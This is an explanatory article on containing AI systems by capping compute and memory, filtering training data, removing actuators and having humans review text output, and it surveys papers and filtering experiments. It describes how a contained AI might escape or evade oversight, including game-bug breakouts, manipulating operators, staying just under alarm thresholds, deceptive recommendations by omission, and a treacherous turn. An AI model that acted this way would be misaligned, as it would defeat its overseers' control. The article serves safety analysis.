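# Containing an AI system by limiting its computing power, memory and interfaces, with people reviewing its text output

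## What the proposal is and where it came from

Containment is an approach to AI safety that limits what an AI system can do to the world by restricting its surroundings, whatever its goals are. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than people so that researchers could study their output and use it safely. Later writers took up the idea under the names "boxing" and "confinement". Most had in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but the measures they proposed apply to weaker systems too.

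In its fullest form the proposal places four restrictions on a system:

- The system runs under a resource cap, a fixed limit on the computing speed, storage, working memory or running time that it may use.
- People choose what information reaches it, both at the start and later.
- It has no interface through which it could act. Its machine has no network connection and controls no other software or equipment.
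- It puts out only text, and a person reads that text before anyone does anything with it.

A system under the last two restrictions is a text-only system, meaning its only intended effect on the world is text that a person reads. It also has unintended effects, since every computer gives off heat, noise and radio waves. The reviewer is the person who reads the text and decides whether to act on it. An actuator is a device or program that turns an output into a change in the world, such as a valve, a circuit breaker or a program that places trades. The proposal amounts to putting a reviewer between the system and every actuator.

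In an invented example, a company that runs a regional power grid installs an AI adviser in its control room. The adviser runs on a single cabinet of computers with a fixed number of processors, a fixed amount of memory and no network connection. When the operators want advice, they load a disc that records how much power each line is carrying, the voltage at each substation and which circuit breakers are open. They then type a question, such as how to relieve a line running at 104 percent of its rated load. A printer produces a slip that recommends opening one breaker and closing two others, and forecasts that the load will fall to 91 percent. The operator on duty reads the slip and either does the switching from a separate console or declines.

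### Why restrict the surroundings

Containment is attractive because it is supposed to work even if the system's goals are wrong, which can happen without any malice. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives a thought experiment about a very capable system whose only objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly able as a person.) The system explores the game thoroughly, including its bugs, which are as much a part of its world as running and jumping. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, and the system could use such code to set its score to the largest number that fits in the score field. If the surrounding software stores scores in a wider format, an even higher score may be possible, but to reach it the system would have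 to break out of the game into the host computer. By then it would have broken out of a restricted environment twice and gained an enormous reward each time. From the host computer it might discover the internet and, through it, many other Mario games with low scores.

The grid adviser could also go wrong in a more ordinary way. Suppose its developers rewarded it for keeping line loads low. It might then recommend disconnecting a town, since that would lower them. If the adviser controlled the breakers, this mistake would cause a blackout, but it can only print its recommendation, which an operator can refuse. A recommendation whose bad effects the operator cannot see is a harder case.

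Testing may not reveal a system's bad goals before people rely on it. Babcock and his co-authors point out that a test of whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe to run. They also expected that a system that knew it was being tested would probably try to pass, even if it lacked the property being tested for. There is now evidence for part of that worry. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. This does not establish that any particular model has bad goals, but it makes a safeguard that works without knowing the goals look more valuable.

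A common reply is that people can always switch a computer off, but the off-switch depends on containment and cannot replace it. The science writer Brian Clegg made this reply in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book. Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little attention to ways of cutting the machine's power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. This is a good answer for the adviser in its cabinet, but not once a copy of the system is running elsewhere or the system has found another way around the switch. With this in mind, Babcock and colleagues define containment as the problem of making the off-switch work, by preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorization and by keeping people's observations of it trustworthy.

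They also say that a container should close unintended channels in and out, protect log files from the system, and support automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong. It should let researchers repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep experiments from communicating with one another. All this should work even for a system much more intelligent than its developers expected. In a follow-up on the design of such software, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list the dangers as leaks of information, cyberattacks from inside the container, and social engineering, which means manipulating people into granting access or help.

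Their container is for testing, however, while the grid adviser is in daily use. Researchers can discard a suspicious test result, but the control room installed the adviser to use its output, so containment can't block all of its influence on the world.

### Capability control and motivational control

Containment is a form of capability control, which researchers use to mean methods that limit what a system can do. Motivational control instead shapes what the system is trying to do. Armstrong (2013) makes this distinction in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* and adds checks and balances, which aim to catch misbehavior that the barriers failed to prevent. One of his checks is to compare several separate systems' answers to the same question.

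Within capability control, Armstrong separates physical measures from what he calls epistemic ones. Physical measures deny the system motors, tools and any access to a factory. Epistemic measures limit the information that goes in or comes out, in the extreme case by allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". He prefers crude physical barriers, writing that a clever system might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". This is probably the best argument for the physical half of the proposal, because removing a network card blocks the attacks that need one, however intelligent the system becomes.

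Bostrom's book divides capability control differently. As *Superintelligence 13* summarises it, boxing reduces contact between the system and the outside, while stunting reduces the system's own abilities or information. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its interests, and tripwires shut the system down when it crosses some boundary. Of the four restrictions, removing interfaces and allowing only reviewed text are boxing, while capping resources and filtering information are stunting. Bostrom sees boxing as difficult because a useful system must interact with the world somehow, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. He also sees a problem with stunting, because a system weak enough to be harmless may be too weak to help.

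Armstrong accepts that a complete solution to motivational control would solve the whole problem, so that developers could rely on it instead of containment. But he worries that the safest motivations and the easiest ones to verify tend to come from different methods. Training a system through rewards is much easier than writing out its goals in exact mathematical form, but it is far harder to check that the trained system is doing what its trainers hope. Developers of current AI models use reward training heavily, so they face this difficulty.

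Armstrong also argues that a safe question-answering system is strictly easier to achieve than a safe autonomous one. He imagines libertarians, communists, religious groups and others each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to give its AI most of the group's own values, and the results would conflict. If the same groups wanted a system that only answers questions, they would all describe the same system, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. He measures the difference in difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A full set of human values takes far longer to describe than "stay confined and answer accurately", so on this measure the autonomous system is many orders of magnitude harder, though he says readers need not take the figure literally.

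The argument shows that the aim is easier to state, but it may not be easier to meet, because answering "accurately" can be harder than it sounds. The grid adviser could print only true sentences and still steer its operators by leaving out the best option. Armstrong himself accepts that a system could push people in a chosen direction through the content of its answers.

Researchers disagreed from early on about how well containment was already understood. Armstrong thought that researchers probably had a good idea of how to do capability control, and that further study would bring only minor gains. Babcock and his co-authors found in 2016 that no available software met all their requirements for a container, though they believed engineers could build one mostly from existing techniques. Their view is better supported, because they examined the candidate tools one at a time and listed known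 security flaws in several.

Early proponents made modest claims for containment. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, addressed a problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers, how to keep a superintelligence in an environment from which nothing leaks. He proposed a protocol that "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the system. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety researchers, think a box is unlikely to hold such a system in the long term. They distinguish between preventing the system from interacting with the world and preventing it from persuading somebody to let it out. In role-plays, humans playing the AI have persuaded others to release it. *Superintelligence 13* raises the concern that a contained system only delays matters until somebody less careful builds an uncontained one, but suggests that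 this may be too pessimistic, since a contained system might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable position.

### The 2012 oracle paper and its assumptions

The fullest early treatment is *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). It is about oracles, an older research term for AI systems that only answer questions. Making a superintelligence safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, so they wanted to know how safe a system could be made if it acted in the world only by answering. They analysed and criticised the possible methods of control, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

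Nobody had built such a machine, so they had to make assumptions about its design. They assumed that the oracle runs on a single bounded piece of hardware in a known place, that its operators can shut it off and restart it at will, and that its background information sits in a separate read-only store, which the operators can attach or detach.

Each assumption supports some of the controls. Walls and guards can only surround a system that has a definite location. Restarting the system lets operators wipe whatever it has accumulated, and Armstrong's companion paper recommends doing this after every run because it prevents certain long-term plans from forming. A detachable store would let people decide what the system knows for each question. The grid adviser is designed to fit the first two assumptions. Whether it can fit the third depends on how current AI systems work.

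### What would be inside the box today

A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often many billions of them. In training, software feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it means feeding in some text and computing a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in AI to letting models use more computing power at this stage to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

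A chat model returns text for a person to read. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines, often many in a row, and agents are now in everyday use. The same model can be used for both, and it produces only text in either case. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, perhaps to search a database or send a message. An ordinary program recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats.

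Whether a model is text-only therefore depends on what it is connected to. The grid adviser could operate the breakers directly, with the same weights, if someone connected its cabinet to the switching system and wrote a fairly short program to pass along its requests. So the restriction is easy to impose on an existing model and about as easy to remove.

Some of the 2012 assumptions fit this design better than others. Companies commonly run many copies of a model across several data centres, which breaks the assumption of one substrate, although the owner of a single isolated machine can restore it. The assumption that operators can restart the system holds well, because they can reload the same file and begin from the same state, provided they have not let the system keep notes between sessions. The assumption of a detachable store fits poorly. Operators can withhold a manual or a disc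 of readings, but most of what a model knows is in its weights, mixed in with its ability to reason and write, so they cannot remove it as a separate module.

The limit set by the cabinet's fixed hardware also differs from the computing thresholds in AI law. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took a total of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Crossing that threshold brings legal duties for the developer but doesn't restrict the machine that later runs the model. A resource cap restricts that machine's operations per second, gigabytes of memory and hours of running time.

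A machine far too small to train a very capable model may still be large enough to run one. Suppose the adviser's cabinet performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one high-end AI chip. Training a model that requires 10²⁵ operations would take it 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years. But it could run a model that someone else had trained within months in a large data centre, as long as the weights fitted in its memory.

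## Caps on computing power and memory

Proposals for a resource cap often run four different limits together. In the grid adviser's cabinet they would work like this:

| Limit | What it bounds | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | How quickly the adviser computes an answer | Thinking much faster than the people who supervise it |
| Working memory | The size of model that can run, and how much data it can work on at once | Running extra copies, or simulating itself or the outside world in detail |
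| Permanent storage | The files that survive when the power goes off, including the weights | Hoarding knowledge, or hiding programs and notes |
| Memory kept between questions | What the adviser carries over from one slip to the next | Plans that take many answers to complete |

Engineers set the computer's speed, working memory and storage when they choose its parts. Whether the AI remembers anything from one question to the next depends on how the operators run the machine, since they can start every question from the same state even if it has terabytes of storage.

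A cap on speed limits an AI system's total computation only if its running time is also capped. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cabinet performs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in a minute, and a machine a thousand times slower would exceed that total within a day. Running time matters because current "reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out.

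### Resetting after every answer

Armstrong recommends a reset after every answer, an idea proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), a survey of containment measures, also includes it.

The reset helps when a plan depends on something the system has to accumulate. For example, an adviser that kept its memory could learn over two hundred slips that the night-shift operator approves anything with a forecast below 90 percent. A copy that starts fresh with each slip can't learn this. The reset also helps with a system whose only goal is a high score on its present answer, because it has no later answer to sacrifice this one for.

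Limiting memory does much less outside those cases. A single slip can be enough for a harmful recommendation to cause damage. A system that has goals for the distant future may not need memory either, because every fresh copy has the same weights and can reach the same conclusion, such as that the adviser should give good advice until the operators stop checking it. The disc of readings also acts as memory outside the machine, because it shows which breakers are open and therefore what the operators did with earlier slips.

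### A cap at human level

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to put numbers on a cap. "Artificial stupidity" is their term for limits that developers deliberately add so that a system performs a task about as well as a person. They wanted an AGI to have no more resources than a human brain, so they first estimated the brain's resources.

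For storage, they multiply about 100 billion neurons by about 5,000 potential synapses each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At one bit per synapse, this gives an upper bound of roughly 10¹⁵ bits. They concede that neuroscientists do not know how synapses encode information, and that some synapses may hold several bits. For speed, they use Bostrom's estimate of at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. They also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's figure of about 100 million instructions a second, which is a billion times lower and looks like a mistake for 100 million million.

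The caps they recommend are much tighter than the brain estimates. They judge more than 10 GB of storage unsafe, because a system could then keep a copy of Wikipedia and have direct access to "all human knowledge". They suggest about 10 Mb, based on Alan Turing's 1950 remark that a capacity of 10⁷ would be practicable for a machine that imitates a person in conversation. They would give the system a short-term store with room for two or three pointers into its long-term memory, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. They would also add delays like those in human thinking, such as a tenth of a second to process a complex image and more time for a choice among many options.

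The paper confuses bits with bytes, which are eight bits each. Turing counted in binary digits, so his 10⁷ is 1.25 megabytes. The paper gives the size of Wikipedia and the price of disc space in "Gb", but those figures are really in gigabytes, so its upper limit, in the same unit, makes sense only as 10 gigabytes. The suggested size is therefore 8,000 times smaller than the unsafe one, not 1,000 times smaller as the paper's notation implies. The same confusion inflates the price of brain-scale storage. 10¹⁵ bits is 125,000 gigabytes, which costs $6,250 at the paper's 5 cents a gigabyte, not the $50,000 it gives. Wikipedia's compressed text was about 12 gigabytes at the time, so the limit meant to exclude it would have done so only narrowly.

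Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge several weaknesses in their design. It assumes that the first AGI will come from neural networks that emulate parts of the brain. Preventing the system from improving itself may be very difficult and may conflict with keeping it open to correction. A system so heavily constrained may not be capable of general intelligence, and the design could not be extended to build a safe superintelligence. The worry about heavy constraints looks well founded at the suggested size of 1.25 megabytes, which holds 2.5 million weights at 4 bits each, thousands of times fewer than an 8-billion-weight model has.

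### Speed and quality of intelligence

Bostrom worries that "stunting" may leave a system too weak to help. But a system stunted too little may be able to overcome its handicaps, according to a summary of his book at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Finding the right level is harder still because intelligence varies in more than speed. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as the guide to capability control, describes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, though it need not be faster at the tasks people can do. Similarly, a chess beginner with ten hours for each move still loses to a grandmaster who takes ten seconds.

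A cap on operations per second directly limits only speed. If the adviser's cabinet ran ten times slower, a slip that took one minute would take ten, but the recommendation on it could be the same. An operator who could not spot a bad side effect before would be no better able to spot it now. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that a system held to human speed could still be "qualitatively superintelligent", and that, since evolution did not necessarily make the brain's methods efficient, a machine might do much more with the same number of operations. They therefore add limits in software, including deliberate human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. They hope it would spoil any plan for a takeover, which seems optimistic, since people with this bias still carry out plans.

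Slowing a system down may still have some indirect value. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a very fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, and a speed cap would make this take longer.

### The limits and today's machines

The 10-gigabyte limit would have excluded OpenAI's GPT-3, which Turchin called the most powerful AI of 2020, but it now allows, or very nearly allows, a better model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and would need almost 90 gigabytes even if each were stored at 4 bits. At 4 bits each, 8 billion weights take 4 gigabytes and 20 billion take 10. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion. According to Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it took the same amount of computation to train as GPT-3 but does substantially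 better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

The limit still excludes the strongest open models. According to Barnett, their weights total around 1 terabyte, a hundred times the limit. A cap on storage or working memory therefore restricts which models the cabinet can run, at least for now.

The speed bound is much less restrictive. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so two of them reach 10¹⁷, the estimated maximum for a human brain. The 50-petaflop figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and relies on sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. With 16-bit numbers the same chip reaches 4 petaflops, so 25 would be needed. A rule that capped speed at 10¹⁷ operations a second would therefore also have to specify the type of arithmetic.

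The brain estimate may also be far too high to be a safe limit. Steve Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that 10¹⁴ operations a second is a very conservative upper bound on what an AGI needs. That is roughly the speed of a single gaming graphics card, and a tenth of what the adviser's cabinet can do. A commenter objected that activity in the brain is sparse, while graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only on dense blocks of arithmetic. The objection is a reason to doubt that one gaming card would be enough, but it doesn't show that a limit of 10¹⁷ would be safe.

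A cap of 10¹⁷ operations a second is a loose limit for a small model. A model performs about two operations per weight to produce one piece of a word, so a model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion. Under the cap, it could in theory produce about 6 million pieces a second, far more than anyone could read.

Memory speed usually limits a system more than processor speed does, because the machine has to read all the weights for each new piece of text. A Rubin chip reads 19.2 terabytes a second, enough to read a 4-gigabyte model 4,800 times. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the memory speed of a modern computer at about 10 gigabytes a second, which would allow 2.5 pieces a second, close to the pace of speech. Capping memory speed would therefore probably work better than capping processor speed for making a system think at human speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed restricting memory access,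 though they could not say how fast a brain retrieves information. A machine that works on many texts at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them, so a memory cap would limit its total output less.

### How a fixed cap erodes

The cabinet's hardware stays the same, but the software available for it improves. Better designs and training data let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a fixed cap gradually permits more capable systems. Suppose the company chose its cabinet because a dangerous model would need a hundred times more computing power. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, that margin would last a little over four years.

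Researchers have also estimated a roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running a model, which is the activity that a resource cap restricts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had been falling five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effects of competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, the researchers looked only at open models and divided out the decline in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated a 13-fold yearly fall, but that is also a fall in price, not in the number of operations.

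Most other estimates concern training efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's newsletter article gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, the training computation needed for a given ability would halve every two months.

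| Estimate | Activity | Yearly fall in computation | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Running | About 3-fold | 243-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training | 2- to 6-fold | 32- to 7,776-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training | About 10-fold | 100,000-fold |
| MIRI | Training | About 60-fold | About 780 million-fold |

The numbers in the last column are calculated, and the larger ones are poor forecasts. Epoch AI's article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Outsiders often don't know how much computation went into a model, tests become too easy too soon to show a long trend, and some developers tune their models to the tests. A few of the fitted trends imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

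Caps may also erode more slowly for small systems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that, in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design when training took 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Someone who trains a model from scratch on a small machine would therefore gain less than the headline rates suggest.

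But the grid company doesn't need to train anything in its cabinet. It can load a small model that somebody else trained with the help of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation lets a small machine benefit from scale, so the cap probably keeps getting less effective there too.

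None of this happens until someone installs new software. A cabinet that keeps the same weights for ten years will be about as capable as it was at the start. The company would therefore need a rule about which weights the cabinet may load, and would need to reconsider the cap at every upgrade.

### A limit of 64 KiB

One way to counter erosion is to set the cap so low that no improvement in software could matter. As an extreme example, Cogliati argues in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* that a single Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of memory, is almost certainly safe.

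Cogliati reasons that an AI could escape by manipulating people, its physical surroundings or other computers. Manipulating people takes fluent language, and an uncompressed list of 10,000 English words already fills 75,880 bytes. To manipulate its surroundings, the AI would have to simulate them to some degree, and even a crude simulation of a block of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules needs 72,000 bytes. Because the memory is finite, Cogliati hopes people could prove some of this. The argument is weaker for other computers, since viruses much smaller than 64 KiB have spread between machines for decades. Cogliati therefore wants the AI's computers kept off any network, and warns that enough of them joined together might exceed the limit.

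An adviser of this size would be little more than a calculator. It could store a few thousand line readings and do simple sums with them, but it could not discuss a fault with an operator.

In a later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati adds that lowering a limit can make things worse. An ethical AGI probably needs more hardware than an unethical one, because it has to work out whom its actions would harm. A limit set between those two requirements would allow only the unethical kind. A commenter replied that the chance of getting an ethical system at random is infinitesimal anyway, so the gap hardly matters. Either way, the argument applies more to laws that limit everyone's computers than to one company's cabinet, where people choose which model to run.

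### What caps can still do

Caps are more promising as a way to hinder an AI system and give warning than as a way to limit its intelligence. Turchin is concerned with the "treacherous turn", when a system that has seemed cooperative starts to work against its owners. Such a system would probably want to improve itself and would have to do so unnoticed, but the most effective methods use a lot of resources, which makes them hard to hide. Building a model of itself, for example, would more than double its computation, and a machine whose memory was already full would have no room for the model.

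A tight memory cap also makes retraining a model harder, but doesn't rule it out. Running a model with 8 billion weights takes about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, plus some room for the text. Retraining it with common methods takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes. Other methods adjust only a small set of added weights and need far less memory.

Turchin would also set alarms on energy use, memory and the number of calculations, and shut the system down if any of them exceeded the amount allowed for a problem. In the control room, these alarms could catch an unscheduled training run or a second program running at night. A dishonest recommendation need not set them off, because a language model uses nearly the same computation on each piece of a word whatever the text means. The limits also can't be very tight, because diagnosing a complicated fault may take many more intermediate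 steps than answering a routine question.

A storage cap can leave no room for a second copy of the system in the cabinet, but a small system is easier to copy elsewhere. Turchin notes that a system of several petabytes could not easily leak over current connections, while one of several gigabytes could, and suggests making the program large on purpose. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 4-gigabyte model takes a little over five minutes to send and a 1-terabyte model about 22 hours. A storage limit that keeps the adviser weak would also make it small enough to steal on a flash drive.

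Turchin thinks that a combination of such measures might contain a system of roughly human ability but would probably fail against a superintelligence, so he wants to cap how many times people use a very powerful system. If each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error, there is about a 90 percent chance that a thousand answers will contain none. That might be acceptable for a laboratory with a few important questions. A control room that asked fifty questions a day would have about a 16 percent chance of getting through a year without such an error.

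## Restricting what the system can know

Whatever hardware a system runs on, people can limit what it is able to plan by keeping information from it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, list several kinds of information that would help a system escape:

- personal information about the researchers who work with it
- manuals for the hardware and software that it runs on
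- books on computer security
- books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship

Books on persuasion and facts about staff would help an AI system manipulate people, while manuals and security books would help it find flaws in its container. A somewhat more capable system could also learn psychology from novels, or learn about its surroundings from general texts on computing, engineering and physics. A system that could run experiments might be able to learn what it needs without any texts.

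The grid company would therefore leave the operators' names, their shift patterns and the make of the cabinet off the disc. It would also hide the thresholds of any alarms on energy and memory use, because an adviser with that information could keep its use just below them.

Security engineers usually distrust this kind of secrecy, or "security through obscurity". A good lock should hold even against a burglar who knows how it works, since somebody will eventually find out. Babcock and colleagues think containment is different because "researchers have control over all of the information" that the system learns from. Developers could in principle choose every text it sees, whereas a lockmaker can't stop burglars from studying its locks.

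Today's developers mostly don't do this. They train a model on text from much of the public web and restrict it afterwards. That text includes manuals for common chips and operating systems, descriptions of known security flaws, and a lot of advice on how to sell things. It may well include the 2017 guidelines, which are free to download. The grid company had no say in the training data, because it gets finished weights from somebody else.

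The company can withhold local facts, such as who works the night shift and how its technicians configured the cabinet, by leaving them off the disc, as long as they have never been published. Withholding general knowledge is up to the developer, who can filter the training data or try to remove the knowledge from the weights later.

### Filtering the training data

Developers worry that users will misuse knowledge about weapons, so most filtering experiments have dealt with that knowledge or a harmless substitute for it. The same methods could keep a system from learning about its container.

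In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data, and the other from data after a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) had removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

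That effect is modest, and choosing a filter was difficult. A larger model had been the best at spotting harmful documents in a set of synthetic examples, but when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a stronger result with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter dropped about 8 percent of the main training set by removing documents that contained several terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. On questions where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

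They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding over ten times as much retraining as models protected only by methods applied after training. But the attack was fairly small. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer.

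O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can score 46 percent on the usual test's original biology questions by always picking the longest answer. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Chen and colleagues drew on the same collection of questions, so a three-point change in their score may be a poor measure of knowledge.

A filter that works on whole documents also misses fragments within them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained it on English documents, but a few of these quoted French phrases, and the model picked up basic French. Information about computer security is similarly scattered, so a filter that removes hacking manuals could easily miss a remark about a security flaw in a discussion of printers.

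Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model could still read the medical words but did not learn to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced them with a blank marker. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size tested, the model trained with blanked-out words predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained on data filtered by document did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at biology. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion weights is still small.

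Besides filtering a subject out of the training data, developers can train a model to be worse at predicting text about it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did both for medical text, adjusting the weights between ordinary training steps. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as one of the same size trained with filtering alone.

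None of these experiments tried to remove persuasion or computer security, and both would probably be harder to remove than medicine. Much ordinary conversation contains some persuasion, and a model that can explain something clearly already has part of the skill. Looking for a bug to fix takes much the same knowledge as looking for one to exploit.

Texts about AI are easier to identify. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for AI systems to deceive people or sabotage their work. A forum post, *the case for removing alignment and ml research*, proposes leaving out anything about a model's own internal workings or about methods for detecting and stopping misaligned systems. The crudest version of this proposal would drop whole discussion forums and a large archive of machine-learning papers. The post suggests that this might greatly improve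 safety with almost no loss of general ability. That is plausible for a grid adviser, which doesn't need the material, but a model without it would be much less useful to AI safety researchers.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. It would suit the grid company, which could apply it to a model it had downloaded. But so far the erased material has tended to come back easily. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), ordinary retraining on a few dozen examples restored the deceptive behaviour. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was ten times as resistant to deliberate retraining as a leading unlearning method.

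The locked cabinet keeps outsiders from retraining the adviser, and a tight memory cap makes it hard for the adviser to retrain itself. But the company may want to retrain it on ten years of its own switching records, and even harmless retraining can bring back removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn business knowledge, then undid the unlearning by retraining the model on chemistry.

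O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The models with filtered training data learned no more about dangerous biology, but "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics after training, quickly stopped working. A company that intends to retrain its adviser should therefore look for a model with filtered training data.

Filtering does not stop a model from using a fact that somebody supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

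This weakness is partly an advantage for containment. Operators can choose a model that never learned a subject and supply a document about it only when a question requires one. This recreates something like the read-only information store that the 2012 oracle paper assumed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which AI providers could open a database of sensitive knowledge to trusted users only.

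Developers can also make knowledge removable by confining it to a small set of weights during training and deleting those weights before the model is used. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run then produces two models, one with the sensitive ability and one without.

### Virtual worlds

Developers could put the system in a simulated world, instead of filtering facts about the real one, and watch how it behaves there. Babcock and colleagues suggest a virtual environment with as few clues as possible about the outside, and note that AI systems that only play video games are arguably in one already. The system's mistakes in the simulation harm nobody, and it can't easily plan against people if it doesn't know they exist.

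In the strictest version, all of the system's computation would also run inside the virtual world. Developers would then need a proof that even a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about the real one, and Babcock and colleagues doubt that such a proof is feasible. Researchers also don't agree on how many clues would be too many. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could work out much of how the world works from a very small amount of data. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that gaining knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation.

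The more serious difficulty is that people want answers about the real world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom objected in 2012 that an oracle can't answer social questions unless it is given information about people. It might design a bridge from physics alone, but to predict how a city would respond to an evacuation order, it needs to know what frightens people and whom they trust. That knowledge would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues see the same conflict in teaching a system human values, which requires information about what people want. They hope that some of this information would be enough to teach values but too little to allow manipulation. For now, they expect that developers will have to reveal enough to weaken secrecy as a defence against manipulation.

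Current models have been trained on a great deal of text about the real world, including simulations and safety tests, so a virtual world can't hide the outside from them. Developers can still use one for testing, provided that the models behave there as they would elsewhere.

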